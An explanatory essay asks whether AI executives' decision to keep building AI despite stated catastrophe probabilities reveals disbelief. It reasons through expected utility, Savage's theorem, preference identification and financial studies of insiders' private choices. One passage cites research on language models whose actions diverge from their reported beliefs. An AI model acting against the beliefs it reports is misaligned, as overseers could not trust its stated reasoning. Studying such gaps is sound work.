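# What AI executives' conduct shows about their beliefs on catastrophe: separating belief from values and incentives

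## What AI executives say about catastrophe, and the argument from what they do

The chief executives of several companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) have warned for years that the technology could end in catastrophe, and some have estimated how likely that is. Yet they also lead the race to build it. Some observers conclude that the executives do not believe their own warnings. Others think that they believe them and are reckless, or that they believe them and have a defensible reason to continue. The dispute depends on the older, more general question of how far anyone can infer a person's beliefs from their conduct.

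Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly", which covers more than extinction, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, has put the chance of AI destroying the world as high as 20 percent. It also quotes Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who said on a podcast that he was optimistic but conceded that "the underlying risk is actually pretty high". Sam Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI was founded, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", according to the journalist Garrison Lovely's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?* (2024). Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, all signed the Center for AI Safety's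 *Statement on AI Risk* in 2023.

That statement is a single sentence urging the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", on a level with other dangers to whole societies, such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction Industry Leaders Warn*. It contains no probability and no demand that anyone stop work, so an executive could sign it and still train a larger model without contradicting it. The percentages came in other settings. People in the field call such a figure p(doom), an informal name for someone's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Some speakers mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

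The question reached a wide audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team there, backed him in a reply. Axios reported that Coxon's post drew over 110 million views. Many people saw Hubinger's reply as either a public-relations blunder or fear marketing a few weeks before Anthropic's planned share offering.

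### Four readings of the same conduct

Several critics suspect that AI executives' warnings of catastrophe serve their business interests. Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that companies hoping to be worth trillions need customers and investors to think their product is immensely powerful. A machine that could wipe out civilization could presumably also handle routine office work, so a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising". The philosopher Michael LaBossiere (2026), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, sees the warnings as a bid for favorable rules, since frightened governments might impose regulations that rich incumbents can meet but newcomers cannot. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from the harms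 of data centers and AI weapons while the executives grow rich.

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) made the regulatory charge three years earlier in *Why AI Will Save the World*, using a comparison from American Prohibition. Baptists wanted alcohol banned because they thought it was ruining society, while bootleggers wanted it banned because they sold it illegally. He argued that the bootleggers of AI are chief executives who would profit from a government-protected cartel. He counts the builders who voice fear among the Baptists, as people who would pass a polygraph, yet he explains the gap between their words and their deeds as a way of claiming credit for important work without seeming to boast. He advises readers to "watch their actions, not their words".

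There is a good deal of evidence against the cruder versions. Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, observes that Amodei was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology. Alexander also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no product to promote, in which over half gave at least a 10 percent chance to human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Lovely adds that if talk of extinction sold AI, the heads of the biggest technology firms ought to join in, but as of 2024 Musk was the only one to state the risk outright. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, compared the technology to a microwave oven.

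All this makes it hard to hold that the executives invented the fear to sell products. It is a much weaker objection to Serazio, who says the warnings work as a sales pitch whether or not anyone intends it, and it doesn't count against Philip Ball's account in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*. Ball thinks the industry cultivated a myth of its own genius so successfully that its leaders "now seem to believe this myth themselves". On that account, the warnings make the product look impressive and the speakers mean them. Much of the public debate confuses showing that a warning helps the speaker's business with showing that the speaker disbelieves it.

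A second group of critics believes the executives' fear is more or less genuine and is appalled that they build the technology anyway. The technology site Gizmodo put the objection in lay terms: "You don't have to build the doom machine!" Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a longer case in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online companion to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They draw a comparison with bridge engineers, who aim for a probability of serious structural failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years. Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilization at 10 to 25 percent, which is at least ten thousand times that limit. Yudkowsky and Soares, who think the true danger is even higher, do not suppose that such people are monsters. They suggest that researchers who casually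 trade p(doom) figures at work get used to them, and that founders of bold companies tend to overrate their own chances.

The bridge comparison is incomplete, though. An engineer who refuses to build an unsafe bridge prevents the harm, because the bridge doesn't get built. The executives deny that their own refusal would prevent a catastrophe. Musk, who says he dragged his feet on AI for years, explained in 2025 that "it's happening whether I do it or not" and that he would rather take part than watch. Amodei goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he argued that holding back deprives people of the benefits or simply leaves AI to authoritarian powers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the picture of AI development as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He says the risk depends on who builds the systems and how, and that a careful company can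 bring the total risk below what it would have been without that company. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe AI was possible.

Musk defends his conduct by claiming that his abstaining would change nothing. Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic's abstaining would make things worse. The blogger Sean Goedecke offers a related explanation, suggesting that someone who believes AI could end humanity might still work on it because a system that powerful could also save humanity. David Krueger, an AI researcher who told Canadian parliamentarians that the publicity-stunt theory is "demonstrably false", described the executives as desperate. In testimony recorded at openparliament.ca, he said they want something to step in and defuse the race but generally do not believe that anything can. The problem with the defense is that it comes largely from the people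 whose conduct is in question, and it depends on what would have happened without their companies, which nobody can observe.

Finally, some people draw no conclusion about what executives believe. Lovely describes a view on which executives' conflicts of interest are so strong that their statements carry no information. The same reasoning applies to their actions, since a person who stands to make a fortune from AI might well build it whatever he believed about the danger. Lovely sympathizes with this view but thinks one can still learn from what executives say, what they leave out and how both change. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine. He objects to letting the head of the company that is winning the race, and is preparing to sell shares, decide how fast the race should go. That objection applies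 whether or not Amodei believes what he says.

### The popular argument in premises

People who infer disbelief from conduct seldom write the inference down. It goes something like this:

1. Someone who believed that advanced AI had a 10 to 25 percent chance of ending in catastrophe would stop building it.
2. The executives have not stopped building it.
3. Therefore, the executives do not believe it.

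The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. Premise 2 holds. Amodei and Altman both called for slower development in September 2026, but Altman wrote that pacing does not mean stopping, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). A critic must therefore reject premise 1, which assumes a theory of how belief leads to action, though it sounds like common sense.

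The word "believed" needs care because the executives report a credence, which is a person's degree of belief in a claim on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who thinks rain is a little less likely than not might have a credence of 0.4 in rain. An executive with a credence of 0.25 in catastrophe thinks it probably will not happen. Amodei made this point about his own range, remarking that it left a 75 to 90 percent chance that everything goes fine. Premise 1 therefore has to mean that a minority chance of something terrible is enough to make a person stop, not that someone certain of doom would stop.

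Whether it is enough depends on what else is at stake. The standard tool for such comparisons is expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability and summed. A traveler with a 5 percent chance of losing a $1,000 suitcase faces an expected loss of $50. If only money matters, the traveler should pay $20 to insure it but not $80. The right decision differs even though the traveler's credence is the same in both cases, so a credence alone does not determine what someone should do.

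Economists often work in the opposite direction, inferring what people want from what they choose, on the assumption that they choose rationally. They call this method revealed preference. If a shopper takes pears when apples cost the same, the shopper presumably likes pears better. The popular argument adapts this method to infer what executives believe from what they choose, on the assumption that everyone wants humanity to survive. This inference works only if several other conditions hold, which are not stated in premise 1.

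First, the executive must care more about survival than about whatever building AI brings. That can't be taken for granted. Yudkowsky and Soares recall that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, called Musk a "specieist" for favoring humans over digital forms of life, and that Musk himself said that even if AI turned out badly, he would at least like to be alive to see it. A person with goals like these could think catastrophe very likely and keep building AI without inconsistency.

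He must also care enough about the future. A discount rate measures how much less weight a person gives an outcome for each year it is delayed. Somebody who prefers $100 today to $110 in a year has an annual discount rate above 10 percent. At 10 percent, a disaster ten years away counts for a little under two-fifths of what it would count for today, while one three years away counts for about three-quarters. Coxon said that people building AI fear extinction by the end of the decade, and ordinary impatience gives them little reason to disregard a disaster that soon.

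Another consideration is counterfactual impact, the difference between what happens given an actor's choice and what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, for illustration, that an executive puts the chance of catastrophe at 20 percent if his company continues and 19 percent if it quits. He then has to weigh one percentage point of risk, rather than the full 20 percent, against the benefits of building. If he instead thinks the chance would rise to 22 percent without his company, he believes stopping is more dangerous than continuing. Musk's and Amodei's defenses both challenge premise 1 on these grounds.

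The argument also assumes that executives are free to act on their beliefs. Axios describes the firms as under tremendous pressure from shareholders, bosses and even government to be first to superhuman intelligence. A chief executive who would prefer to stop may only be able to resign, which would not shut down the company, and may expect a less worried successor.

The last requirement is integrity of mind, meaning that the belief a person states also guides what they do. Smokers often fail to meet it. A man who quotes the lung-cancer statistics and then lights a cigarette may still believe them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect something similar of AI executives. They write that what people say in public, what they tell themselves and what they actually anticipate can "come unglued", and that some of these speakers may accept the arguments in the abstract without ever having pictured the deaths.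 This complicates their charge of recklessness, because such an executive is not quite lying about the danger but does not fully believe in it either.

If any of these conditions fails, a believer might not stop, so premise 1 is false as stated. A weaker, more plausible premise is that people who hold the belief are more likely to stop than people who do not. Some insiders with similar fears have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, quit OpenAI in 2024, and Alexander reports that he risked about $2 million in equity by doing so. On the weaker premise, an executive's decision to keep building is some evidence of disbelief, but it could be very slight evidence if most believers in the executive's position would also have kept building.

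## Why one choice cannot reveal both beliefs and goals

Suppose an executive must either build advanced AI or abstain. If he builds, there is a probability p of catastrophe, which he counts as a loss of size L, and a probability 1 − p that things go well, which he counts as a gain of size G. Both are measured in his own utility, so they include everything he cares about, from the lives of strangers to his place in history. Setting the value of abstaining at 0 favors the popular argument, because it assumes the danger disappears if he abstains, which the executives deny.

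The expected utility of building is (1 − p)G − pL. He prefers to build when this is above zero, which happens when

G/L > p/(1 − p).

At p = 25 percent, the right-hand side is 0.25/0.75, so he builds if the gain is more than one-third of the loss. In other words, he builds if he thinks catastrophe is less than three times as bad as success is good. That limit rises to nine times at 10 percent and 99 times at 1 percent.

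An observer who sees an executive build learns that the inequality holds, but many pairs of p and G/L satisfy it. A credence of 25 percent fits if the gain is half the loss, 10 percent fits if it is a fifth, and 1 percent fits if it is a fiftieth. The choice does rule out some pairs, since someone who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance and thinks it ten times as bad as success is good would not build. Critics who infer disbelief have in effect chosen a value for the ratio. If extinction is at least a thousand times as bad as success is good, then anyone who builds must put its probability below about one in a thousand, and a stated 25 percent can't be sincere. The arithmetic is right, but the executive may not share the critics' valuation. Someone who trusts the 25 percent can use the same inequality to conclude that the executive values success at more than a third of the loss he fears,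 for whatever reason.

Statisticians and economists call this a failure of identification, meaning that even unlimited data of the same kind could not single out one explanation. If the executive built ten more models at the same stakes, each decision would yield the same inequality.

### Savage's theorem and money after a catastrophe

Knowing how a person ranks every possible act would seem to reveal both their beliefs and their goals, and a 1954 theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage appears to prove that it does. An act here assigns a consequence to each state the world might be in. Savage proved that if the ranking obeys certain axioms, the person behaves as though maximizing expected utility, with exactly one probability for each event and utilities that are unique apart from the choice of a zero and a unit. As Baccelli (2017) explains in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, the idea behind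 the theorem is to infer beliefs from bets. Someone who would rather have $100 if it rains than $100 if it stays dry presumably thinks rain more likely.

That follows only if $100 is worth as much to her in the rain as in the dry. Savage's result needs the value of a consequence not to depend on the state in which it arrives, and without that assumption the uniqueness disappears. If an observer multiplies the probability of a state by some factor and divides the utilities in that state by the same factor, their product doesn't change, and expected utility depends only on those products. Tsakas (2023), in *Belief identification by proxy*, writes the adjustment as

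u′(s) = [μ(s)/μ′(s)] × u(s),

where μ(s) is the person's actual probability for state s, u(s) is the utility of a consequence in that state, and μ′ is any other set of probabilities that gives every state a positive chance. Under the new pair, every act has exactly the expected utility that it had under the old one.

An executive who gives catastrophe a 25 percent chance, and expects a gain of 4 from success and a loss of 8 from catastrophe, values building at 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 × 8 = 1. If the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 percent, the loss is multiplied by 25 to 200, and the gain shrinks to about 3.03, the value is still about 0.99 × 3.03 − 0.01 × 200 = 1. Rescaling the gains and losses of every other option that depends on these states by the same two factors leaves the values of those options unchanged too. An executive who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely and twice as bad as success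 is good would therefore make the same choices among these options as one who thinks it is very unlikely but 66 times as bad as success is good.

The error can be large in ordinary life. Tsakas imagines a woman whose husband is paralyzed but may recover within a year. She is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90 percent chance of recovering. But she may value money far more if he can enjoy it with her. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her when he recovers, the same indifference means she thinks his chance is only 10 percent.

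When the economist Robert Aumann put a similar case to Savage in a letter, Savage conceded that the difficulty was grave but, as Tsakas recounts, chose to put up with it until someone found a better approach. Baccelli develops Aumann's case, in which a Mr. Smith awaits an operation that will either cure his wife or kill her. Suppose he thinks the two outcomes equally likely. If her death would halve the pleasure he takes in money, he will bet as if the probability of her death were one in three. If her death would leave him so devastated that no sum mattered, he will pay nothing for a bet that pays only if she dies, and Savage's method will imply that he thinks her death impossible. In both cases Mr. Smith's preferences satisfy all of Savage's axioms, so an observer can't detect the error by checking them.

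Human extinction is the most extreme version of the devastated husband's case, because nobody would be left to spend the winnings. An executive who puts the probability of extinction at 25 percent and one who puts it at zero would both refuse to buy a contract that pays a million dollars if humanity goes extinct. If they agreed about every outcome short of extinction, they would also make the same choice between shares and bonds, since neither would be worth anything to them afterwards. A catastrophe that left people alive, such as a loss of control over society, is closer to the milder case. Money would keep some of its value, so an executive's bets would imply a credence that was too low but still above zero.

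Executives defend their decision to build AI partly by what would have happened without them. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (2026) generalizes Savage's model so that the value of a decision can depend on outcomes that other decisions would have produced. Even in this model, an observer who sees only the comparisons a person makes within one situation cannot separate that person's probabilities from their utilities, because any other pair with the same product fits equally well.

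Savage's framework is also awkward for a decision like this one, since it separates a person's acts from the states of the world, and building AI may change how likely the catastrophe is. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey devised a theory in the 1960s that drops the separation, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its central theorem. In it an act is a proposition like any other, with both a probability and a desirability. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could come true, weighted by how probable they are. Here preferences fail to fix a unique probability even without any appeal to the value of money, unless desirabilities are unbounded in both directions. Set the average desirability over all possibilities to zero. Then for a constant c, the pair

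P′(A) = P(A) × (1 + cV(A)) and V′(A) = V(A)/(1 + cV(A))

ranks all propositions exactly as the original probability P and desirability V do, provided that 1 + cV(A) is positive for every proposition A.

Suppose that catastrophe has probability 0.25 and desirability −3, while its absence has probability 0.75 and desirability 1, so that the probability-weighted average desirability is zero. With c = 0.2, catastrophe gets probability 0.10 and desirability −7.5, and its absence gets probability 0.90 and desirability of about 0.83. As long as no more specific outcome has a desirability of −5 or below on the original scale, the same complete preference ranking fits a probability of either 10 or 25 percent, the two ends of Amodei's range. Preferences do fix the relative probability of two things the person values equally, but that helps little in comparing a catastrophe with a success.

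Baccelli (2019) examined bettors who can influence the event they bet on, as an archer can when he bets on his own aim, and concluded that this influence is in general not enough to reveal their beliefs when utility depends on the state.

### When the person may also reason badly

The argument so far assumes that the executive consistently maximizes expected utility. Critics who call executives reckless or self-deceived reject that assumption, which allows many more explanations of his conduct. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as two parts. A reward function records how much the person values each action in each situation. A planner turns that reward function into conduct and contains all the person's rationality and bias. An executive's credence in catastrophe belongs to the planner, since it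 isn't one of his goals.

Even perfect knowledge of what a person would do in every situation, which nobody has in practice, would not be enough to identify the person's goals. For any pattern of conduct and any reward function, there is some planner, meaning a rule that turns rewards into conduct, that connects the two. This is true because one possible planner produces the observed conduct regardless of the reward.

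Such a planner seems contrived, and the usual way to avoid contrived explanations is to prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates an explanation. Any explanation that fits the conduct must contain enough information to reproduce it, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that does so. Several absurd explanations are barely longer than that program. In one, the person values nothing and acts by fixed habit. In another, he values each thing he does for its own sake, at the moment he does it. In a third, he hates everything he does and always picks the option he considers worst.

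A sensible explanation of someone's behavior stays about as simple if we reverse both the goal and the competence it assumes. A competent man who wants humanity to survive behaves identically to a man who wants it to end but always chooses what serves that goal worst, and the two descriptions are about the same length. We therefore can't use simplicity to decide between a goal and its opposite.

This result assumes a reasonable programming language, since in a rigged one any explanation can be short. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that simplicity favors the absurd explanations over the sensible one. Their reasons are that a realistic account of someone's biases needs a lot of detail, that people disagree about what counts as rational, and that nobody has found a simple procedure for extracting goals from behavior.

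People nevertheless infer one another's motives every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and how they tend to go wrong, and that they could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. The claim that anyone who feared catastrophe would stop building is an assumption of this kind. It might be a good one, but the executives' conduct can't justify it.

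With such assumptions in place, a program can infer preferences even from mistaken or inconsistent choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that estimates what a simulated person likes from the route he takes to lunch through a small grid of streets. It allows for two specific failings. The person may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed noodle shop is open. He may also be inconsistent over time, like someone who prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 but, when the thirtieth day comes, would rather take the $100 than wait another day for the $110.

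In one scene, the walker takes the shortest route toward a vegetarian café but goes into a donut store on the way. A program based on near-perfect rationality would have to treat part of the walk as random error. Evans and colleagues' program can explain the whole walk as the behavior of someone who preferred the café when he set out and failed to foresee the temptation. In another scene, the walker takes a longer route that avoids the donut store, as someone who foresaw the temptation would.

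The researchers compared the program's inferences with those of human subjects in three experiments. In the first, 120 people knew that the walker had accurate information and had seen him favor the café before. They rated temptation, or the avoidance of it, as the best explanation. In the second, people without that background explained the walks in their own words, 31 for one scene and 40 for the other. They ranked false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation, and their three leading explanations matched the program's. In the third, 50 people saw the walker choose donuts twice and the café once. Even so, 54 percent concluded that he preferred the café, and the program gave that conclusion a probability of 59 percent. A program that did not allow for time inconsistency inferred that he preferred donuts.

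In the first two experiments, people judged nearly the same walk. Those who knew the walker's tastes saw it as a sign of weakness, while those who didn't saw it as a sign of a mistake or a liking for donuts. Similarly, a chief executive who keeps building while promising to stop if things become dangerous could be following a sensible plan, or he could be wrong to expect that he will resist the temptation to continue. Observers will choose between these explanations according to what they already think of him.

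The experiments tested only whether the program agreed with human judges. The walkers were simulated, so they had no real beliefs or goals against which to check the program's answers or the judges'. The 54 percent figure also had a margin of error of 7 points, so the true share may not be a majority. Evans and colleagues avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem only because they gave the program a short list of human failings to consider. That list is fairly obvious for a choice of lunch, but much of the disagreement between the critics and the executives is about what belongs on it for a decision about the future of humanity.

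### What would separate belief from goals

The most direct remedy is to vary the stakes while knowing what they are worth to the person. For example, an experimenter might offer a gamble with a loss worth 100 to the person and slowly raise the gain. Someone who first accepts when the gain reaches about 11 believes the chance of loss is about 10 percent, and someone who holds out until about 33 believes it is about 25 percent. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025) applies related reasoning to laboratory subjects who earned a known reward for correct judgments. If a subject never makes errors, each choice shows only which side of a threshold the belief lies on, so a range of beliefs fits. If subjects make random errors, and make them more often when the options seem nearly equal, experimenters can in principle recover the belief itself from how often each choice is made over enough repetitions.

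Recovering beliefs and utilities from choices can be much harder in practice. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) simulated decision-makers whose beliefs and utilities he had set, then tried to recover both from their choices. He even granted Savage's assumption that a consequence has the same value however it comes about. The choices showed quite well how closely a decision-maker followed expected utility, but they barely narrowed down the beliefs or the utilities, because a change in one could nearly cancel a change in the other. Adding lotteries with stated odds makes the utilities recoverable in principle, but at realistic sample sizes it reduced the uncertainty about them by less than 1 percent compared with the same number of ordinary choices. Choosing the lotteries more carefully might help, which Helzner leaves for future work.

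Extreme outcomes add a further difficulty. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2017) illustrates it with a person who always prefers larger numbers. However many pairs of numbers strictly between 0 and 1 he compares, his finite record of choices is compatible with smooth preferences that rank 0 above 1. The researcher has to rule out such preferences by assumption, for example by assuming that more is better. Extinction from AI is likewise an extreme that nobody has experienced, and there is no agreed way to weigh it against the benefits of success.

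Nobody has offered AI executives a graded series of gambles with catastrophe as a possible outcome. Their financial stakes have changed as small laboratories grew into companies preparing to sell shares, but the competition and the evidence of danger changed over the same years, so an outsider can't isolate the effect of the money.

A second solution is to learn the person's goals separately. Baccelli describes a method, due to the economists Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, that would ask Mr. Smith to rank combinations such as "$100 and the operation has succeeded" against "$0 and the operation has failed", or lotteries over them with stated odds. Because the questions supply the probabilities, his answers reveal only what he values, and the researcher can then divide that out of his real bets to find his beliefs. But nobody can choose whether the operation has succeeded, so the rankings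 are hypothetical. Baccelli argues that any complete solution must go beyond real choices in this way when the person has no influence over the event. The method can show that the devastated husband ignores bets on his wife's death because money would no longer matter to him, but it still can't determine how likely he thinks her death is.

Tsakas proposes an indirect method that uses only ordinary bets. Suppose the paralyzed husband enters a drug trial with a 50 percent chance of receiving the real drug. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which pill he took, so her bets about the pill reflect her beliefs. Suppose she gives an 80 percent chance that he got the drug if he recovers and 40 percent if he doesn't. Those two figures average to 50 percent only if she puts his overall chance of recovery at 25 percent. It follows that she gives him a 10 percent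 chance of recovering on the placebo, which is what she believed his chance of recovery was before the trial.

The same method might work for an AI catastrophe that people survived, but it fails for extinction because the researcher would need to pay executives for correct answers in a world without people. Tsakas's theorem assumes that the person has something at stake in every state, and his extension of it excludes states where the person has nothing at stake.

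No one has used either method to measure AI executives' goals. Their statements about their goals are scattered and sometimes alarming, as with Larry Page's complaint that Musk favored humans over digital life. An observer who assumes that executives value what most people value is assuming the goals that their conduct was supposed to reveal.

The economist Charles Manski points out in *Measuring Expectations* (2004) that observed choices may fit many combinations of preferences and expectations, so researchers have commonly assumed particular expectations. He argued that they should instead ask people for their subjective probabilities. Several AI executives have given percentages, though not for the same event. If an executive's answer is sincere, we can use it as p and infer something about his values from his decision to build.

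Asking executives how likely they think catastrophe is works only if they act on the probability they report. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) develops a test of this for language models that could in principle apply to people. If an agent acts on its reported belief, an observer who knows that belief should not be able to predict the action any better by also knowing the circumstances. If knowing the circumstances does improve the prediction, an unusual attitude to risk can't by itself explain the discrepancy between report and action, as long as circumstances affect how the agent weighs its options only through what it believes. The test needs many reports paired with many actions, which an executive who gives a figure every year or two while making one continuous decision to build doesn't provide.

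Several different choices by the same person can help too. An, Hu and Xiao (2018) show that, in some models of repeated decisions, people's choices over time can reveal both their expectations and their preferences, and they apply the method to survey data on women's decisions about paid work. Such methods draw on many people facing comparable decisions, whereas only a handful of people run frontier AI companies. But besides deciding whether to build, those few hold or sell shares, plan for their families and spend their own money, and these decisions involve different goals and different amounts of outside pressure. Economists have inferred insiders' beliefs about their own industries from such private choices, though in cases where money would have kept its value if the worst happened.

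## How researchers have recovered insiders' beliefs from private choices

A company can pay someone to do what they privately think is unwise, but it has less influence over how they manage their own savings or when they buy a house. Financial economists have used these choices to work out what insiders believed about their own companies and markets. This was possible because the economists also had comparison groups, later prices that showed who had been right, and rival explanations with different predictions.

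### Chief executives who held their options too long

Large American companies pay their chief executives partly in stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the grant. If that price is $10 and the share now trades at $16.70, the option is 67 percent "in the money". Most executive options last ten years, and the holder can use them in full after about four. An outside investor does best to wait, because he keeps the chance of further gains and can spread his risks elsewhere. A chief executive can't spread his risks so easily, because he isn't allowed to sell the options or bet against his company's shares, and his career depends on the same company. If he dislikes risk, he should cash in once the share price has risen far enough.

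In *CEO Overconfidence and Corporate Investment*, the economists Malmendier and Tate (2004) looked for executives who kept stock options they should have exercised. Their data cover 477 large American firms from 1980 to 1994. To set a threshold, they used a standard model and assumed that an executive is moderately risk-averse and has about two-thirds of his wealth in company stock. On those assumptions, he should exercise at least part of an option that is 67 percent in the money in its fifth year. Of the 113 executives who faced that situation at least twice, 58 repeatedly kept their options, and Malmendier and Tate classed them as overconfident. A more conservative measure included only the 85 of 661 executives who had ever kept an option into its final year. The median option kept that long was 253 percent in the money.

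They then examined how the same people ran their companies. An executive who overrates his firm will think investors undervalue its shares, so he will be reluctant to raise money by issuing new ones and will invest more freely when the firm has its own cash. Investment did follow cash flow more closely under the overconfident executives, particularly at firms that depended on issuing shares.

*Who Makes Acquisitions?* (Malmendier and Tate 2007) studies takeovers in a sample of 394 of these firms. Executives who had kept a profitable option into its last year ("late holders") made at least one acquisition in 108 of 662 firm-years, against 343 of 3,249 for the others, so their odds of buying a company were 65 percent higher. Investors also thought less of their purchases. Over the three days around an announcement, the buyer's shares lost an average of 0.90 percent relative to the market when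 the executive was a late holder and 0.12 percent when he wasn't.

The most obvious alternative explanation for late holding is that these executives had good news that the market lacked. If so, waiting should have been profitable, yet those who held past the fifth-year threshold beat the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, only 46 percent of the time. Executives who had held late before were also more likely to do it again, which fits a lasting disposition better than repeated inside information. When Malmendier and Tate separated the late holders who had profited by waiting from those who had lost, only the losers made significantly more takeovers than other executives. The difference between winners and losers was not significant, but inside information is unlikely to explain the losers' behavior.

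Investors reacted badly to takeover bids by executives who held on to their options, which suggests that holding the options did not work as a signal that the firm was sound. The pattern also held for takeovers made after the options had expired, when an executive could no longer use them as a signal. A wish to postpone taxes could explain why he kept the options, but not why he bought other companies.

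Taste for risk is a more serious alternative explanation, because someone who enjoys risk might both keep his options and buy companies. But an executive who merely didn't mind risk would still choose good investments, so investors should have liked his bids. He would also have no special reason to avoid paying with shares or to favor targets in unrelated industries, as the late holders did. The late holders weren't simply slow to act either, since over 68 percent had made other transactions in their personal portfolios in the two years before the option expired. Malmendier and Tate also searched the business press for articles that called each executive confident or optimistic rather than cautious. This measure matched the option measure and led to similar results.

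They do not claim to have excluded every other reason for holding an option. Their measure also rests on an assumption about taste for risk, though the takeover results were similar for any threshold from zero to 100 percent. The method does distinguish two people whose takeovers look the same. An empire-builder who knows that his acquisitions waste shareholders' money should move his own wealth out of the company as soon as he can, while a sincere optimist leaves it in. The timing of option exercise has since become the most common way to measure executives' overconfidence, according to a review by Malmendier and Tate (2015).

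### Whether Wall Street saw the housing crash coming

After American house prices collapsed in 2007–2009, many people assumed that the bankers who packaged mortgages into securities had known what was coming and carried on for the bonuses. Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) tested this in *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* by looking at the bankers' own homes. The researchers preferred homes to company shares as evidence of belief because people may hold their employer's shares out of loyalty.

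They selected 400 people from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference in 2006. Most were vice presidents and managing directors, who were close to the housing market and responsible for pricing the securities. For comparison, they selected 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and 400 lawyers outside real estate, matched to the securitization managers by age and location. They used public records to find every home each person had bought or sold.

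If the managers had foreseen the crash, they should have sold homes during the 2004–2006 boom. In 2005 they sold 2.4 homes per 100 homeowners without replacing them, compared with 4.4 for analysts and 6.0 for lawyers. Because timing a sale is hard, Cheng and colleagues also looked for a weaker sign of awareness: whether the managers avoided buying a second home or moving to a more expensive one. The managers made 12.1 such purchases per 100 homeowners that year, compared with 7.0 for analysts and 8.2 for lawyers. Only the gap with analysts was statistically significant after adjustment for age and for owning several homes.

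The managers' trading also left them worse off by the end of 2010 than if they had kept the homes they owned in 2000, and their shortfall was 2.7 percentage points larger than the analysts'. During the boom, the average price the managers paid rose from 3.2 to 3.4 times their income, much the same change as among analysts. People who expected their bonuses to dry up would have spent less relative to their income.

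Analysts were a useful comparison because many worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom, so bonuses alone can't easily account for the difference. Location doesn't explain it either. In 2004–2005 the gap between managers and analysts was wider in Southern California, where the bubble was larger, than around New York. Cheng and colleagues also considered whether the managers had foreseen a crash but planned to leave the losses to their lenders. The managers borrowed about the same share of the purchase price as the others and did not favor states where a lender can take only the house after a default. They sold slightly more homes in 2007 and 2008, but mainly after losing their jobs.

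People who sold mortgage securities did worse with their own homes than people who bought the securities, even though the sellers might have been expected to know how bad the securities were. This result bears directly on the suspicion of cynicism.

Cheng and colleagues couldn't see whether managers had bet against housing in some other way, though such bets were difficult and expensive. They tested beliefs about house prices in general, not about the risky subprime loans inside the securities. Their evidence counts against the claim that these insiders generally knew a crash was coming, but it doesn't show why they missed it. They may have been optimistic because their jobs and bonuses rewarded optimism.

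### Analysts who address two audiences

Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2014), in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?*, studied statements rather than purchases. Stock analysts publish recommendations to buy or sell a share and forecasts of the company's earnings. Small investors tend to follow the recommendations, while large institutions pay more attention to the forecasts. An analyst who sincerely overrates a company should be too optimistic in both, whereas one who only wants small investors to buy has a reason to inflate the recommendation but much less reason to inflate the forecast, especially since managers like forecasts they can beat.

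Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that this second pattern was common and was associated with conflicts of interest, such as when the analyst's employer also did underwriting business with the company. An analyst may honestly recommend a company with poor earnings if its shares are cheap enough, but that does not easily explain why such mismatches are more frequent among analysts whose employers stand to gain from them.

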